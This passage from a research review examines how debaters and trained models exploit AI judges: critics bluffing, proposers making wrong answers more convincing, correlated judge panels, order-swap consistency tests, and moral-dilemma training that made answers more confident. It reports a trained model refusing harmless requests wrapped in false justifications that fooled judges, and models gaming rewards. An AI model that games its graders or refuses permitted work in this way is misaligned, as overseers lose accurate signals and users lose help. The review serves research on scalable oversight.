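|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 95% | 50% | 90.5% | 0.46 |
| Late | 30% | 10% | 36% | 0.13 |

By the end, the judge is wrong more often than not, which is clear reward hacking by Kenton and colleagues' definition. But the judge is still three times as likely to accept a right solution as a wrong one. Training compares several solutions to the same problem, so it continues to make right solutions more probable. Arcadia Alignment, a scalable oversight research group, also makes the general point that the proposer can improve as long as the judge's verdicts are informative on average.

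A critic that attacks every solution equally lowers all the rewards for a problem by a similar amount, and most of this cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the average. A critic's exploitation therefore tends to weaken the signal that trains the proposer rather than reverse it. The baseline proposer's tricks did more damage because they raised the rewards of particular solutions. A wrong solution with invented approval could earn more than a right one without it, which would reverse the signal and make training favour the wrong solution.

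This protection is limited, because if the critic wins every debate, all the solutions receive the same reward and the proposer has nothing to learn from. Accuracy should then stall, but it collapsed in the preliminary DeepMind runs without word limits. Something else must have made the proposer worse, perhaps rewards for the few solutions that still won for bad reasons.

### Optimising each side separately

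Reinforcement learning changes the proposer and critic together, so it is hard to tell which change helped. Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N to separate the two effects. For each question, it sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. After reading each exchange, a judge model estimated the probability that the solution was right. Each question took about 52,500 calls to the debater model and cost about $500.

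With all the samples in hand, they could calculate the effect of any amount of selection without generating more text. If a pool contains N solutions and one of them has rank r, where rank N is the best, the probability that best-of-n selects it is

$$P = \left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The first term is the probability that none of the n draws ranks above this solution, and the second is the probability that all of them rank below it. In a pool of 50, the top solution has a 2% chance of selection when n is 1, 18% when n is 10, and 33% when n is 20. For the critic, the ranking is reversed, because the best critique is the one that lowers the judge's estimate most.

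A stronger critic might help the judge reject flawed solutions. In an invented example, three critiques of solution X leave the judge's estimate of its correctness at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, because only the third finds its fatal flaw. All three critiques of solution Y leave the estimate at 0.6. Averaged over the critiques, X scores 0.63 and beats Y. If the critic always uses the critique that lowers the estimate most, X scores 0.1 and Y wins. But if the third critique of X had persuaded the judge of a flaw that didn't exist, the stronger critic would have eliminated a correct solution.

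The debaters in the main tests were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning switched off, and the judge was Qwen3.6-35B, which gave one-word verdicts. The 28 questions covered competitive programming, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly more than 5% but no more than 60% of the time.

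Without a critic, selecting solutions for the judge's approval raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the visual puzzles but lowered it on the programming questions. Adding a critic reduced exploitation of the judge on the programming and Lean questions, lowering the proposer's win rate and raising its accuracy. A rebuttal from the proposer raised accuracy further on the programming questions and puzzles. On Lean, it lowered accuracy but raised the win rate, so the rebuttals may have persuaded the judge to accept faulty proofs.

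More text gives the judge and debaters more computation, so the researchers also compared debate with a proposer that had a larger thinking budget. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on Lean.

Optimising the critic made almost no difference to average proposer accuracy, but this doesn't prove that a better critic is useless. Selecting the strongest critiques from a limited pool made the estimates noisier, and Arcadia Alignment considers the question unresolved. A brief follow-up found that most of the benefit of extra critiques came from averaging over them, which gives a steadier estimate of each solution. Choosing the harshest critique added little, except on programming questions when the debate included a rebuttal.

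The effect of a stronger critic also varied by question. It helped on five of the ten programming questions, usually because the critic could calculate a case in which the program failed. On one question it made things worse, and even the strongest critic could not find such a case.

One successful critique persuaded the judge with a wrong answer. The program it criticized was supposed to calculate how many random moves a walker needs, on average, to visit every point of a network. For a line of three points with the walker starting in the middle, the program gave 6. The critique said the correct answer was 4, and the judge's estimate of the probability that the program was right fell to zero. Both answers were wrong. The first move takes the walker to one end, and reaching the other end takes four more on average, so the correct answer is 5. A weaker critique of the same program had considered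 this case, calculated 6 and found no error. The judge apparently didn't check the arithmetic, and rewarded the critique that confidently reported a discrepancy.

### Comparing the three experiments

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so they can't show which difference caused a particular result. But some explanations fit the evidence better than others.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
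|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-N |
| Limit on critiques | 50 to 150 words, with a penalty | 768 tokens | One to three paragraphs, by instruction |
| Last speaker | Critic, or proposer after a rebuttal | Critic | Critic, or proposer after a rebuttal |
| Judge | Flash Lite with reasoning, weakened in some runs | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debaters' own model | Open models, usually without reasoning |
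| Difficulty for the proposer | Right slightly under 67% of the time at the start | Close to its ceiling before the researchers restricted its reasoning | Right 5% to 60% of the time on the main questions |

The word limit is a plausible reason why the critic dominated in one reinforcement-learning experiment and not in the other. When Kenton and colleagues removed their limit, their critic behaved more like the one in the concurrent experiment. But 768 tokens is not much room either, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The harsh critics in the concurrent experiment complained mostly that proofs were incomplete. That complaint should have been less effective with the DeepMind judge, which was told to consider only whether the final answer was correct.

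The critic could make a late reversal only because it spoke twice and had the last word. Speaking last doesn't explain all the exploitation, because the DeepMind critic also spoke last in the main experiment, where the judge remained fairly reliable. Giving the proposer the last word helped with the weakened DeepMind judge and on two of Arcadia Alignment's tasks, but it reduced accuracy on Lean.

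The evidence is most consistent on the effect of judge strength. Weakening the DeepMind judge made the critic shift from mostly quibbling to bluffing, and a stronger judge slowed the exploitation in the concurrent experiment. However, letting Arcadia Alignment's judge reason on the programming questions raised accuracy when there was no critic but otherwise changed little. The critiques and rebuttals, which came from a stronger model, seem to have helped more than extra reasoning by the weaker judge.

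The proposer without a critic deteriorated in the DeepMind experiment but kept improving in the concurrent one. Task difficulty could explain the difference, since tricks spread more easily on hard problems. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model had nearly mastered MATH before the researchers restricted its reasoning. The concurrent runs may also have been too short to show a decline.

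The results are hardest to reconcile on whether the critic needs training. In preliminary DeepMind runs, a fixed critic was no better than none, while Arcadia Alignment found that a fixed critic worked about as well as an optimised one. Best-of-N may not push the proposer far enough to expose the difference. It only selects among 50 solutions that the original model wrote, whereas reinforcement learning can gradually teach the proposer new ways to defeat a fixed critic and spread a successful trick from one problem to the next. Arcadia Alignment suggests that training the critic may start to help only once the proposer has learned to exploit a debate with a fixed one.

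## Why is exploitation harder to notice without an answer key?

In the experiments on stories and mathematics, researchers detected exploitation by comparing verdicts with an answer key. Open questions, such as moral dilemmas and philosophical problems, have no answer key, so researchers cannot calculate any measure that depends on one. They can still see the reward, the debater's win rate against its earlier versions, and the debates.

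Reward and win rate rise both when a debater learns to argue better and when it learns to exploit the judge, so it is hard to know when to stop training or which checkpoint to keep. In Kenton and colleagues' run without a critic, for example, a developer who saw only the reward would have chosen one of the later, less accurate checkpoints. Without an answer key, developers have to rely on training to settle at a good checkpoint.

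Evaluating the trained model with another language model may not reveal the exploitation either. Wang and colleagues could tell when exploitation began because they had added the bias to the judge themselves. They also tested their models on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers to varied requests. A model trained with a judge that favoured self-praise scored 23.7 on a test of instruction-following, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the added bias, but it scored higher on Arena-Hard, 10.5 against 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that habits learned from a biased judge can also earn higher scores from the model that compares the answers.

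### Rising approval, flat accuracy

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far a judge's approval can rise without any gain in accuracy. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered grade-school math problems from GSM8K and then judged its own answers. For each training question, Zhou sampled four answers, paired answers the model had accepted with ones it had rejected, and used DPO to make the accepted ones more probable. A separate program compared the final answers with the answer key, which played no part in the judging or training.

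On 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate (the share of all answers it accepts) rose from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs, while accuracy stayed near 0.20.

The pass rate depends on three quantities. If a is the model's accuracy, R the share of right answers that the judge accepts and W the share of wrong answers that it accepts (the false-positive rate), then

$$\text{pass rate} = aR + (1-a)W$$

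Zhou gives both acceptance rates for one of the three runs.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (a) | 0.209 | about 0.20 |
| Right answers accepted (R) | 0.964 | 0.965 |
| Wrong answers accepted (W) | 0.651 | 0.906 |
| Pass rate from the formula | 0.716 | 0.918 |

This run showed the mildest effect, so its final pass rate is a little below the average. R hardly moved, and the whole increase in the pass rate came from wrong answers that the judge now accepted. When Zhou repeated the measurement on 128 problems with the judge's weights frozen, W still rose from 0.65 to 0.89, so the wrong answers had become more convincing.

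Measuring the judge's error rates before training would not have helped. A developer who knew the initial values of R and W, and assumed they still held, would have solved the formula for a and concluded from a pass rate of 0.918 that accuracy had reached about 85%.

Subtracting accuracy from the pass rate gives the amount by which the judge overstates the model's performance:

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)W - a(1-R)$$

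Since W can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong. The gap can reach 80 percentage points for a model that is right 20% of the time, but only 16 for one that is right 84% of the time. When Zhou let the model reason before answering, its initial accuracy was 84% on a related set of problems, and the gap after training was about 9 points. The gap can therefore be largest when a model is near the limit of its ability, which is also when developers are most likely to want a judge's help.

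The large gap comes from a restricted setting. Zhou deliberately held accuracy down by switching off the model's reasoning and asking for short answers in a fixed format. Even training with the answer key as the reward raised accuracy by only about 3 points, so the model had little to learn in this format except how to persuade. The model also faced no opponent, and Zhou says the results concern something closer to consultancy than debate.

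A second test, on programming problems, allowed ordinary reasoning and used best-of-N selection instead of training. As N rose from 1 to 16, the gap between the judge's approval and the programs' actual success grew from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of selected programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

A developer watching for padding would have missed the exploitation in the main experiment, because the wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter on average. These answers were tidy but contained arithmetic mistakes. Zhou also trained Gemma 3 12B five times. In three runs, the pass rate rose from about 0.65 to between 0.81 and 0.86, and in the other two it fell slightly. Accuracy stayed between 23% and 25% in all five. A developer who chose the run with the highest pass rate would have kept the model whose wrong answers the judge accepted most often.

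### Why second opinions failed

Without an answer key, a developer might use other judges to check the verdict. Zhou gave the answers from the main experiment to judges of other sizes and model families, none of which had been used in training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the original judge | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
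| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma, if unanimous | 44% | 55% |

A panel that accepted an answer only when all three members agreed still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in the mildest run. Its average over three runs was 65%.

If the three judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have accepted 24% of the wrong answers before training and 47% afterwards, which are the products of the judges' separate rates. The judges' errors therefore overlapped from the start, but the panel did so badly after training mainly because each judge was by then accepting most of the wrong answers on its own.

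Zhou argues that all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, so training that makes wrong answers more plausible to one judge makes them more plausible to the others too. If that is right, changing the voting rule can't solve the problem, because every vote still depends on how plausible the answer looks. Using the unanimous panel as the training judge made the problem worse. The panel went from accepting 41% of the model's wrong answers to 73%, and a larger judge outside the panel went from 56% to 85%.

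Stronger judges also share many errors, even on texts that nobody has optimised against them. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, so the three judges counted as about 1.4. Their majority verdict was still right 93% of the time on one set of answer pairs, but each judge was nearly that accurate alone.

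*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges from seven model families provided the equivalent of about two independent votes. On the main task, deciding how one sentence relates to another, even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, who disagreed about many items, so some of the judges' errors may have been defensible.

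Both studies needed an answer key to identify the errors. On an open question, researchers can see only whether the judges agree, and a shared bias will also make them agree.

### A judge that answers first

Zhou first told the judge to solve each problem itself and to reject the model's answer if in doubt, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers in a sample of 128 problems. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before making any comparison, and to accept the model's answer only if the two matched. The share of wrong answers accepted fell to 1.2%, although the judge could see the model's answer in both cases.

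A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself. This judge could solve about 93% of the problems, so independent work should have kept its false-positive rate below about 7%. The actual rate was ten times as high, which means that the first instruction had not made the judge work independently and the answer it was shown had influenced its solution.

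Zhou also used a version of this procedure as the training reward, hiding the model's answer until the judge had solved the problem. In three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The procedure therefore prevented exploitation, but it didn't improve the model's accuracy.

Having the judge answer first depends on a judge that can solve the problem. In this experiment, the judge was right 93% of the time when it could reason and about 20% of the time when it had to answer without reasoning. Debate, however, is meant for judges that are weaker than the debaters. On the programming problems, answering first reduced the gap for a judge with 8 billion parameters but increased it slightly for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

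Checking a debater's answer against one the judge committed to in advance also requires answers that can be matched. Numbers are easy to compare, but two essays on free will can reach the same conclusion by very different arguments. In a dilemma with two options, the judge can check whether the debater chose the same one, but a match shows only that the debater shares the judge's opinion. Rewarding matches would teach the debater to guess that opinion, which the debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiment were already inclined to follow. Zhou leaves open-ended answers to future work and suggests having the judge commit to grading criteria or tests in advance.

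### A stronger judge in place of the key

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied tasks where no program can check the quality of a response. They used a more capable model, gpt-oss-120b, as a reference judge instead of an answer key. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores, then used these as judges to train other models.

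Some of the training judges gave a score immediately. The models trained with these judges eventually received almost perfect scores from them, while their scores from the reference judge fell. Here, comparing the two sets of scores exposed the exploitation, much as it had in Gao and colleagues' experiments with reward models.

Other training judges reasoned before giving a score. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of these judges, the reference judge's scores also rose, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Someone looking only at the scores would have concluded that the training had worked.

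Liu and colleagues discovered the exploitation by reading the outputs. A Llama 3.1 8B model had learned to refuse harmless requests and surround each refusal with false reasons to approve it, and it did so consistently in the roughly 100 examples they inspected. The reference judge still failed to detect this behaviour after they revised its instructions several times to warn about it.

GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, made the same mistake on Arena-Hard. In the creative-writing section, it preferred the Llama model's responses to those of the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time, which ranked the Llama model above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. The models that Liu and colleagues trained from two Qwen bases did not reach that level, so the trick may have been hard to find or to perform.

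The reference judge was less independent than a real answer key, because the reasoning judges had been trained on its written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues left out that step, the trained models exploited the training judge but no longer scored well with the reference judge. This suggests that the reasoning judges had acquired some of the reference judge's specific weaknesses, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 was deceived as well.

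Tests of the judges before training did not predict the exploitation that followed. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored immediately agreed with the reference judge slightly more closely than a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet the reference judge detected the exploitation that resulted from training with the larger judge and rewarded the exploitation that resulted from training with the smaller one.

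Reading the outputs worked because anyone can tell a refusal from an essay. It would work less well on Zhou's tidy wrong answers, where the reader has to redo the arithmetic. It might fail completely on a moral argument stated only slightly more confidently than its reasons justify.

### What exploitation means on an open question

Exploitation requires the judge to make an error. When a question is open, what counts as an error depends on what would make a verdict right.

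Suppose a nurse discovers that a colleague gave a patient the wrong dose. The patient was unharmed, and the colleague will lose her job if the hospital finds out. One debater argues that the nurse should report the mistake, and the other argues that she should speak to her colleague in private.

When a question has a right answer that nobody knows, exploitation means the same as it does in mathematics and the formula for the pass rate still applies, but a developer can observe only the pass rate. A pass rate of 80% could come from a proposer that is right 80% of the time and a judge that makes no mistakes, or from a proposer that is right 20% of the time and a judge that accepts every right answer and three quarters of the wrong ones.

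The right verdict could also be the one that the arguments would support once each side had made every relevant point and answered every objection. Irving and colleagues take a similar view of their holiday example, in which the reason for choosing a destination is the whole tree of points and counterpoints. On this view, a debater exploits the judge when the judge gives its speech more weight than the arguments in it would carry in the full tree. Beating a careless opponent doesn't necessarily involve exploitation, since the judge may have correctly weighed what it read.

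This view requires a standard of strength independent of the judge's verdict. If "the best argument" means the one the judge prefers, the winner always has the best argument and exploitation is impossible by definition. The holiday debate can end with something the judge can check, such as how long a passport takes, but the debate about the nurse may end with a disagreement over how much loyalty should count against patients' safety, which nobody can settle by looking something up.

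The question may also have no true answer, in which case a verdict would only express an attitude or a preference. No verdict would then be false, so the false-positive rate would have no meaning. The judge could still fail at its task of weighing the reasons. If it favours reporting when that side appears first and silence when the order is reversed, it is responding to the order, which it was not asked to consider. A debater that learns to elicit such responses is exploiting the judge even if neither side is right.

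Exploitation matters even if no verdict on a moral dilemma can be false, because the debater may use the same habits on other questions, as Kenton and colleagues' proposer did on new mathematics problems. A model that learns from moral dilemmas that sounding certain wins debates might also sound certain when it gives medical advice.

### A test that works without a key

Developers can look for exploitation without settling which of these views is correct. They can change how a debate is presented, keep the arguments the same, and check whether the judge's verdict changes.

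A judge's verdict is inconsistent if it flips after a change to the debate that leaves the arguments the same. If the question has a correct but unknown answer, the change doesn't affect that answer, so the two verdicts can't both be right. If the correct verdict depends on which side argued better, the same arguments can't support opposite verdicts. If there is no correct answer, the judge has still treated the same reasons differently.

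Software testers call this approach metamorphic testing. They use it when they don't know the correct output for any one input but do know how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) applies it to model judges by changing the layout, wording or length of a response in ways that shouldn't affect its score. Swapping the order of two speeches is a simpler version.

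Having the judge read each debate in both orders can put a lower limit on its error rate, provided that each debate has one right verdict. Suppose a judge reads 100 debates in both orders and changes its verdict in 20 of them. Each of those 20 pairs contains one wrong verdict, though nobody knows which, so at least 20 of the 200 verdicts are wrong. In general, if the verdict flips in a share f of the debates, the error rate over both orders is at least f/2.

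Researchers could also use the test to find out what a debater has learned. Suppose a trained debater beats its earlier self in 70% of debates, but in only 55% after a third model rewrites every speech in the same plain style. Three quarters of the debater's advantage over an even split therefore depended on something the rewriting removed. That could be an emphatic tone, or it could be a qualification or a piece of evidence that the third model left out by mistake. False alarms are a known problem with metamorphic tests. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a manual check of 937 apparent failures, which found that some were not real.

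Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a judge can be wrong in the same way every time. Zhou's judges might have accepted many of the wrong answers in any layout. Training can also make verdicts more stable without making them better. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), training halved how often a model's verdict flipped when the order changed, but the model's accuracy on a separate moral test fell.

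### When style is part of the argument

The test depends on separating an argument from its presentation, which researchers can't always do. "She will make the same mistake again" is a stronger claim than "she may make the same mistake again", so removing the hedge changes the debater's argument. A vivid description of an overdose may help a reader understand a reason that the phrase "patient safety" leaves abstract. Clear writing also makes it easier to check whether a conclusion follows.

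Some judges are instructed to reward rhetoric. The judge in De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' experiment, for example, treats it as part of argument quality, along with logic and the handling of objections. A debater that learns to write more effectively under such a judge is doing some of what the reward was meant to encourage, so not all of its gain is exploitation.

Researchers have to decide what the judge should consider before they can say which changes it should ignore. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) make this point in *SANE* about automatic tests that apply the same changes to every judge. Formatting may be irrelevant to whether a summary is faithful to its source but relevant to whether it looks professional. Added detail should lower a score for concision but can raise a score for coverage if it supplies something important that was missing. For a moral debate, developers have to choose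 the criteria themselves, and people with different views about moral argument may reasonably choose different ones.

The objection applies to some features more than others. When two debaters write their speeches at the same time, neither the order in which the judge reads them nor the labels "A" and "B" are part of either argument.

Exploitation of tone is the hardest to notice, because tone can be useful evidence before training and useless afterwards. Suppose a debater is emphatic in 60% of the debates where its case is strong and 30% of those where its case is weak. An emphatic tone then doubles the odds that the case is strong, so a judge is right to give it some weight. If training makes the debater emphatic in 95% of debates, whether its case is strong or weak, tone no longer carries any information about the strength of the case. A judge that hasn't changed, and still gives tone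 the same weight, is now biased.

Researchers can look for this change without an answer key by having the debater argue both sides of the same question. If it insists that the nurse is obviously obliged to report her colleague, and then insists just as firmly that she obviously isn't, its confidence depends on the side it is defending, and the judge can't use it to decide which case is stronger.

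## What did training on moral dilemmas with a model judge change?

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small model to argue about moral dilemmas, using the model itself as the judge. As in debate training, the reward depended on which argument the judge preferred and used no answer key. But the judge compared two finished arguments, with no replies between them, so unlike in a debate, no opponent could object to an overconfident claim. The researchers hoped that learning to argue better would also improve the model's moral judgments.

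### A tournament without rebuttals

The dilemmas came from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger model extracted 185 candidates and expressed the two competing duties in each as logical statements. A logic solver then kept the 156 in which a person could fulfil either duty but not both. This filter was meant to stop the model being trained from earning rewards with an easy compromise.

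The researchers made 780 prompts by pairing each dilemma with each of five ethical frameworks: Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory. Each prompt told the model which framework to use but not what to recommend, so two competing arguments could reach the same conclusion.

For each prompt, a Gemma-4 model with about 4 billion parameters wrote eight arguments. It then compared all 28 pairs in both orders, giving 56 verdicts. If the verdict changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. The judge considered 15 aspects of argument quality, grouped under logic, rhetoric and the handling of objections, but only its overall preference counted towards the reward. It was instructed not to let length or style influence it beyond what those aspects required.

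The researchers used the verdicts to estimate a strength s for each argument, with the formula

$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + \nu\, e^{s_j}}$$

where ν is greater than 1 and leaves room for ties. They then subtracted a penalty for length:

$$r_i = s_i - 0.30 \times \frac{\ell_i - \mathrm{mean}(\ell)}{\mathrm{std}(\ell)}$$

Here ℓ is the number of tokens in an argument, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over the eight arguments for that prompt. An argument one standard deviation longer than average therefore had its reward reduced by 0.30. Training favoured arguments whose reward exceeded the average of the other seven. The model was trained only on its visible answers, not its private reasoning. Since the judge and the writer were the same model, the judge changed during training too.

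### How well the judge agreed with people

To check the judge, the researchers used 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments that crowd workers had rated for quality. Each argument had a score between 0 and 1. In the table, a pair is close if the scores differed by at most 0.25, and clear if they differed by more than 0.75. The agreement figures include only pairs where the judge chose the same argument in both orders.

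| | Gemma-4 4B, the judge in training | Gemma-4 31B, for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people, close pairs | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| Agreement with people, clear pairs | 93.3% | 95.0% |
| Order flips, close pairs | 35.1% | 16.6% |
| Order flips, clear pairs | 22.7% | 2.6% |

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that their judge rates arguments much as people do. That is fair for the pairs it decided, where it agreed with people 78.5% of the time overall. But it left a third of all pairs undecided, either because its verdict flipped when the order of the arguments changed or because it declared a tie. If each undecided pair counts as half right, its agreement falls to about 69%, compared with 77% for the larger model.

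The close pairs probably better reflect training, where all eight arguments came from one model answering one prompt. On these pairs, the judge agreed with people only slightly more often than chance. Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the human ratings, which are a weak guide to which of two similar arguments is better. Even so, when verdicts are this uncertain, an argument's tone could determine whether it wins.

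Training did not make the judge more reliable. On pairs it could decide both before and after training, it agreed with people about as often as before (82.2%, compared with 82.4% before training). But it flipped on 38.5% of all pairs, up from 29.9%.

### What the reward favoured

The researchers measured 101 features of the model's writing and compared its answers on its first and second passes through the same prompts. "Must" and "should" became more common, by 1.01 standard deviations, or 0.26 after adjusting for answer length. "Because", "though" and "even if" became rarer, and sentences became shorter and simpler. In an early answer to a dilemma about a public execution, the model wrote that a person has unconditional worth because he can give himself the moral law. In a later answer to the same prompt, it stated what "we must" do to resolve the question.

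The rewards explain much of this change. Among the eight answers to a prompt, those with more words like "must" tended to receive higher rewards, and no other feature of style had a stronger positive link with the reward. Across all the features, the correlation between how much the reward favoured a feature and how much that feature changed was 0.61. But bullet points became more common even though the reward slightly disfavoured them.

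The researchers corrected for order and length but not for tone, and the reward still favoured a decisive tone. Judging the answers in both orders kept verdicts that changed with the order from deciding the reward. The length penalty turned the judge's clear preference for longer answers into a very slight preference for shorter ones.

The answers also grew from 780 words to 1,078 over training, despite the length penalty. The penalty couldn't prevent this because it compares each answer only with the others for the same prompt, so if all eight grow by 100 words, their penalties stay the same. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues see the growth as a side effect of the new style and of training only on the visible answer, and do not think the model was gaming the penalty.

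The change in tone is good evidence of what the reward selected, but it doesn't prove that the model exploited a bias in the judge, because answers with more "musts" may also have been better argued. Rewriting answers to change only their tone could have separated the effect of tone from that of argument quality, but the researchers did not run this test. No person rated the trained model's arguments either.

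The judge's overall preference correlated much more strongly with its verdict on the handling of objections (0.94) than with its verdict on rhetoric (0.53). This seems to count against the idea that the judge simply liked forceful prose. However, the judge gave all these verdicts in a single response, so a firm tone could have influenced every one of them. Words of concession such as "though" also became rarer, which is odd if the judge was mainly rewarding the handling of objections, although a writer can answer an objection without using such words.

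When the researchers trained another copy on dilemmas written by a model, most of the same changes appeared at nearly full strength, so the tone did not come from the nineteenth-century novels. They never trained against a separate, fixed judge, so they can't say whether the tone came from self-judging or would appear with any judge of argument quality.

### Consistency without validity

The researchers then tested the model on three sets of moral questions that it had not seen in training. In MoralChoice, the model chooses between two actions. ELEPHANT contains people's accounts of everyday conflicts. In MORABLES, the model chooses which of five morals fits a fable.

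| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Order flips on ambiguous choices (MoralChoice) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Moral sycophancy (ELEPHANT) | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Acceptance of the user's framing (ELEPHANT) | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Indirect advice (ELEPHANT) | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Accuracy on fables (MORABLES) | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Moral sycophancy here means siding with whoever tells the story. The test gives the model the same conflict from each person's point of view and counts how often the model sides with the narrator both times. Accepting the user's framing means answering within the user's assumptions when the model should have questioned them.

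De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues distinguish consistency under reordering from validity. A verdict is valid if it matches the right answer, where there is one, or is not swayed by a user's doubtful premises.

Training made the model more consistent when choosing between two actions, but the improvement did not carry over to other tasks. The model still sided with both people in the same quarrel almost as often as before. When it judged other people's arguments, the order in which they were presented affected its verdicts more than it had before training.

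Putting four randomly chosen examples in the untrained model's prompt cut order flips to 4.3%, below the trained model's rate. But the same kind of prompting raised acceptance of the user's framing to 81.4%. A developer who looked only at order flips would have preferred the model that accepted the user's framing most often.

The researchers suggest that both changes occurred because a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to reach one, and the easiest premise to use is the one the user supplied. They have not tested this directly.

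The figures for framing and indirectness are less certain than they look because the model scored its own answers. When the larger Gemma model rescored the same answers, it rated 54.3% as accepting the user's framing before training and 58.6% after. Acceptance rose in both models' scores, but the scores differed widely on how common it was. The results on order flips, sycophancy and fables don't depend on a judge. Two variants of the training, one with the model-written dilemmas and one that also trained the private reasoning, produced the same split between consistency and validity, but the researchers ran each version only once.

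Moral training can lower a model's score on a moral test even when there is no judge to exploit. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, trained Gemma-2 27B on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose again and again whether to cooperate. In one version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model's moral reasoning, and the score formed part of the reward. Accuracy on ETHICS, a separate test of moral judgment, fell from 78.0% to 66.5%. It fell to the same level in a version that rewarded moral actions and used no judge. Training on the game's payoffs alone left it at 77.5%. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had no comparable run without a judge, so the judge may not have caused the lower accuracy in their experiment.

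Singh still warns that rewarding moral reasoning may train models to use moral language rather than to act morally. For instance, a model could learn to name ethical theories because the judge scores answers higher when they do, yet still make the same choices.

### Is a decisive answer a better one?

People who ask for advice usually want an answer, so a model that lists considerations without choosing may be of little use to them. ELEPHANT counts indirect advice as a fault, and by that measure the training was a clear success. The larger judge's ratings showed the same improvement, from 11.2% to 0.6%. On this reading, the reward taught the model to commit to an answer, as it should have.

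De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues partly agree. They describe the new style as decisive rather than dogmatic, because the model used "can", "may" and "might" more often, as well as "must" and "should". It also recognised ambiguity in slightly more of the ambiguous scenarios than before (19.1% against 16.0%).

The second piece of evidence is better than the first. "Can" often expresses ability and "may" often expresses permission, so using them more doesn't necessarily show more caution. These words also became rarer under the Kantian prompts, and words of concession declined overall. Still, nothing in the results suggests that the model became fanatical about one framework, since it defended all five in much the same firm tone.

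Firm advice is useful only if readers can learn something from its firmness, which is a problem for the favourable reading. Suppose two sisters quarrel over who should look after their father, and each asks the model for its opinion. An untrained model might side tentatively with each of them, while a trained one might tell each plainly that she is right. With the trained model, both sisters would come away more confident without having learned anything about the quarrel.

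Accuracy on fables fell by only about three points, and matching a moral to a fable is very different from advising a person, so this is modest evidence that training made the model's moral judgment worse. There is stronger evidence that training made the model's answers sound more confident without improving its judgment.

### Other training runs on open questions

The earlier self-play methods that Kenton and colleagues review base their rewards on reference answers or the rules of a game, so they reveal little about open questions. Other researchers have used reinforcement learning on moral questions without a debate. *MoralReason* (2025) uses 680 ambiguous scenarios and rewards both the decision and reasoning that follows an assigned framework. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues say earlier work of this kind was limited to keyword heuristics and fixed rules, which a model could satisfy by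 using the right vocabulary.

In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models on dilemmas from *MoReBench* (2025), for which experts wrote a list of criteria for each case. The judge, a small Qwen model trained to imitate GPT-5's verdicts, checked each answer against the list. With the most successful training method, one model's average score rose from 0.37 to 0.67.

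Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the highly rewarded answers differed in meaning, and found that they varied much less than highly rewarded solutions to mathematics problems. In one dilemma, a brand offers a fashion blogger career opportunities in exchange for a favourable review of a poor dress. The paper prints six answers to this dilemma, two from each of three training methods. All six set out the situation, list pros and cons, and recommend an honest but constructive review with a private message to the brand.

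The criteria don't seem to demand a single conclusion. *MoReBench* asked experts to write good arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas, and the two sets scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55. The blogger's answers may have converged because the compromise is sensible, or because the judge rewarded a familiar template. The spread of answers doesn't show which, and Zhang and colleagues report no check by human readers.

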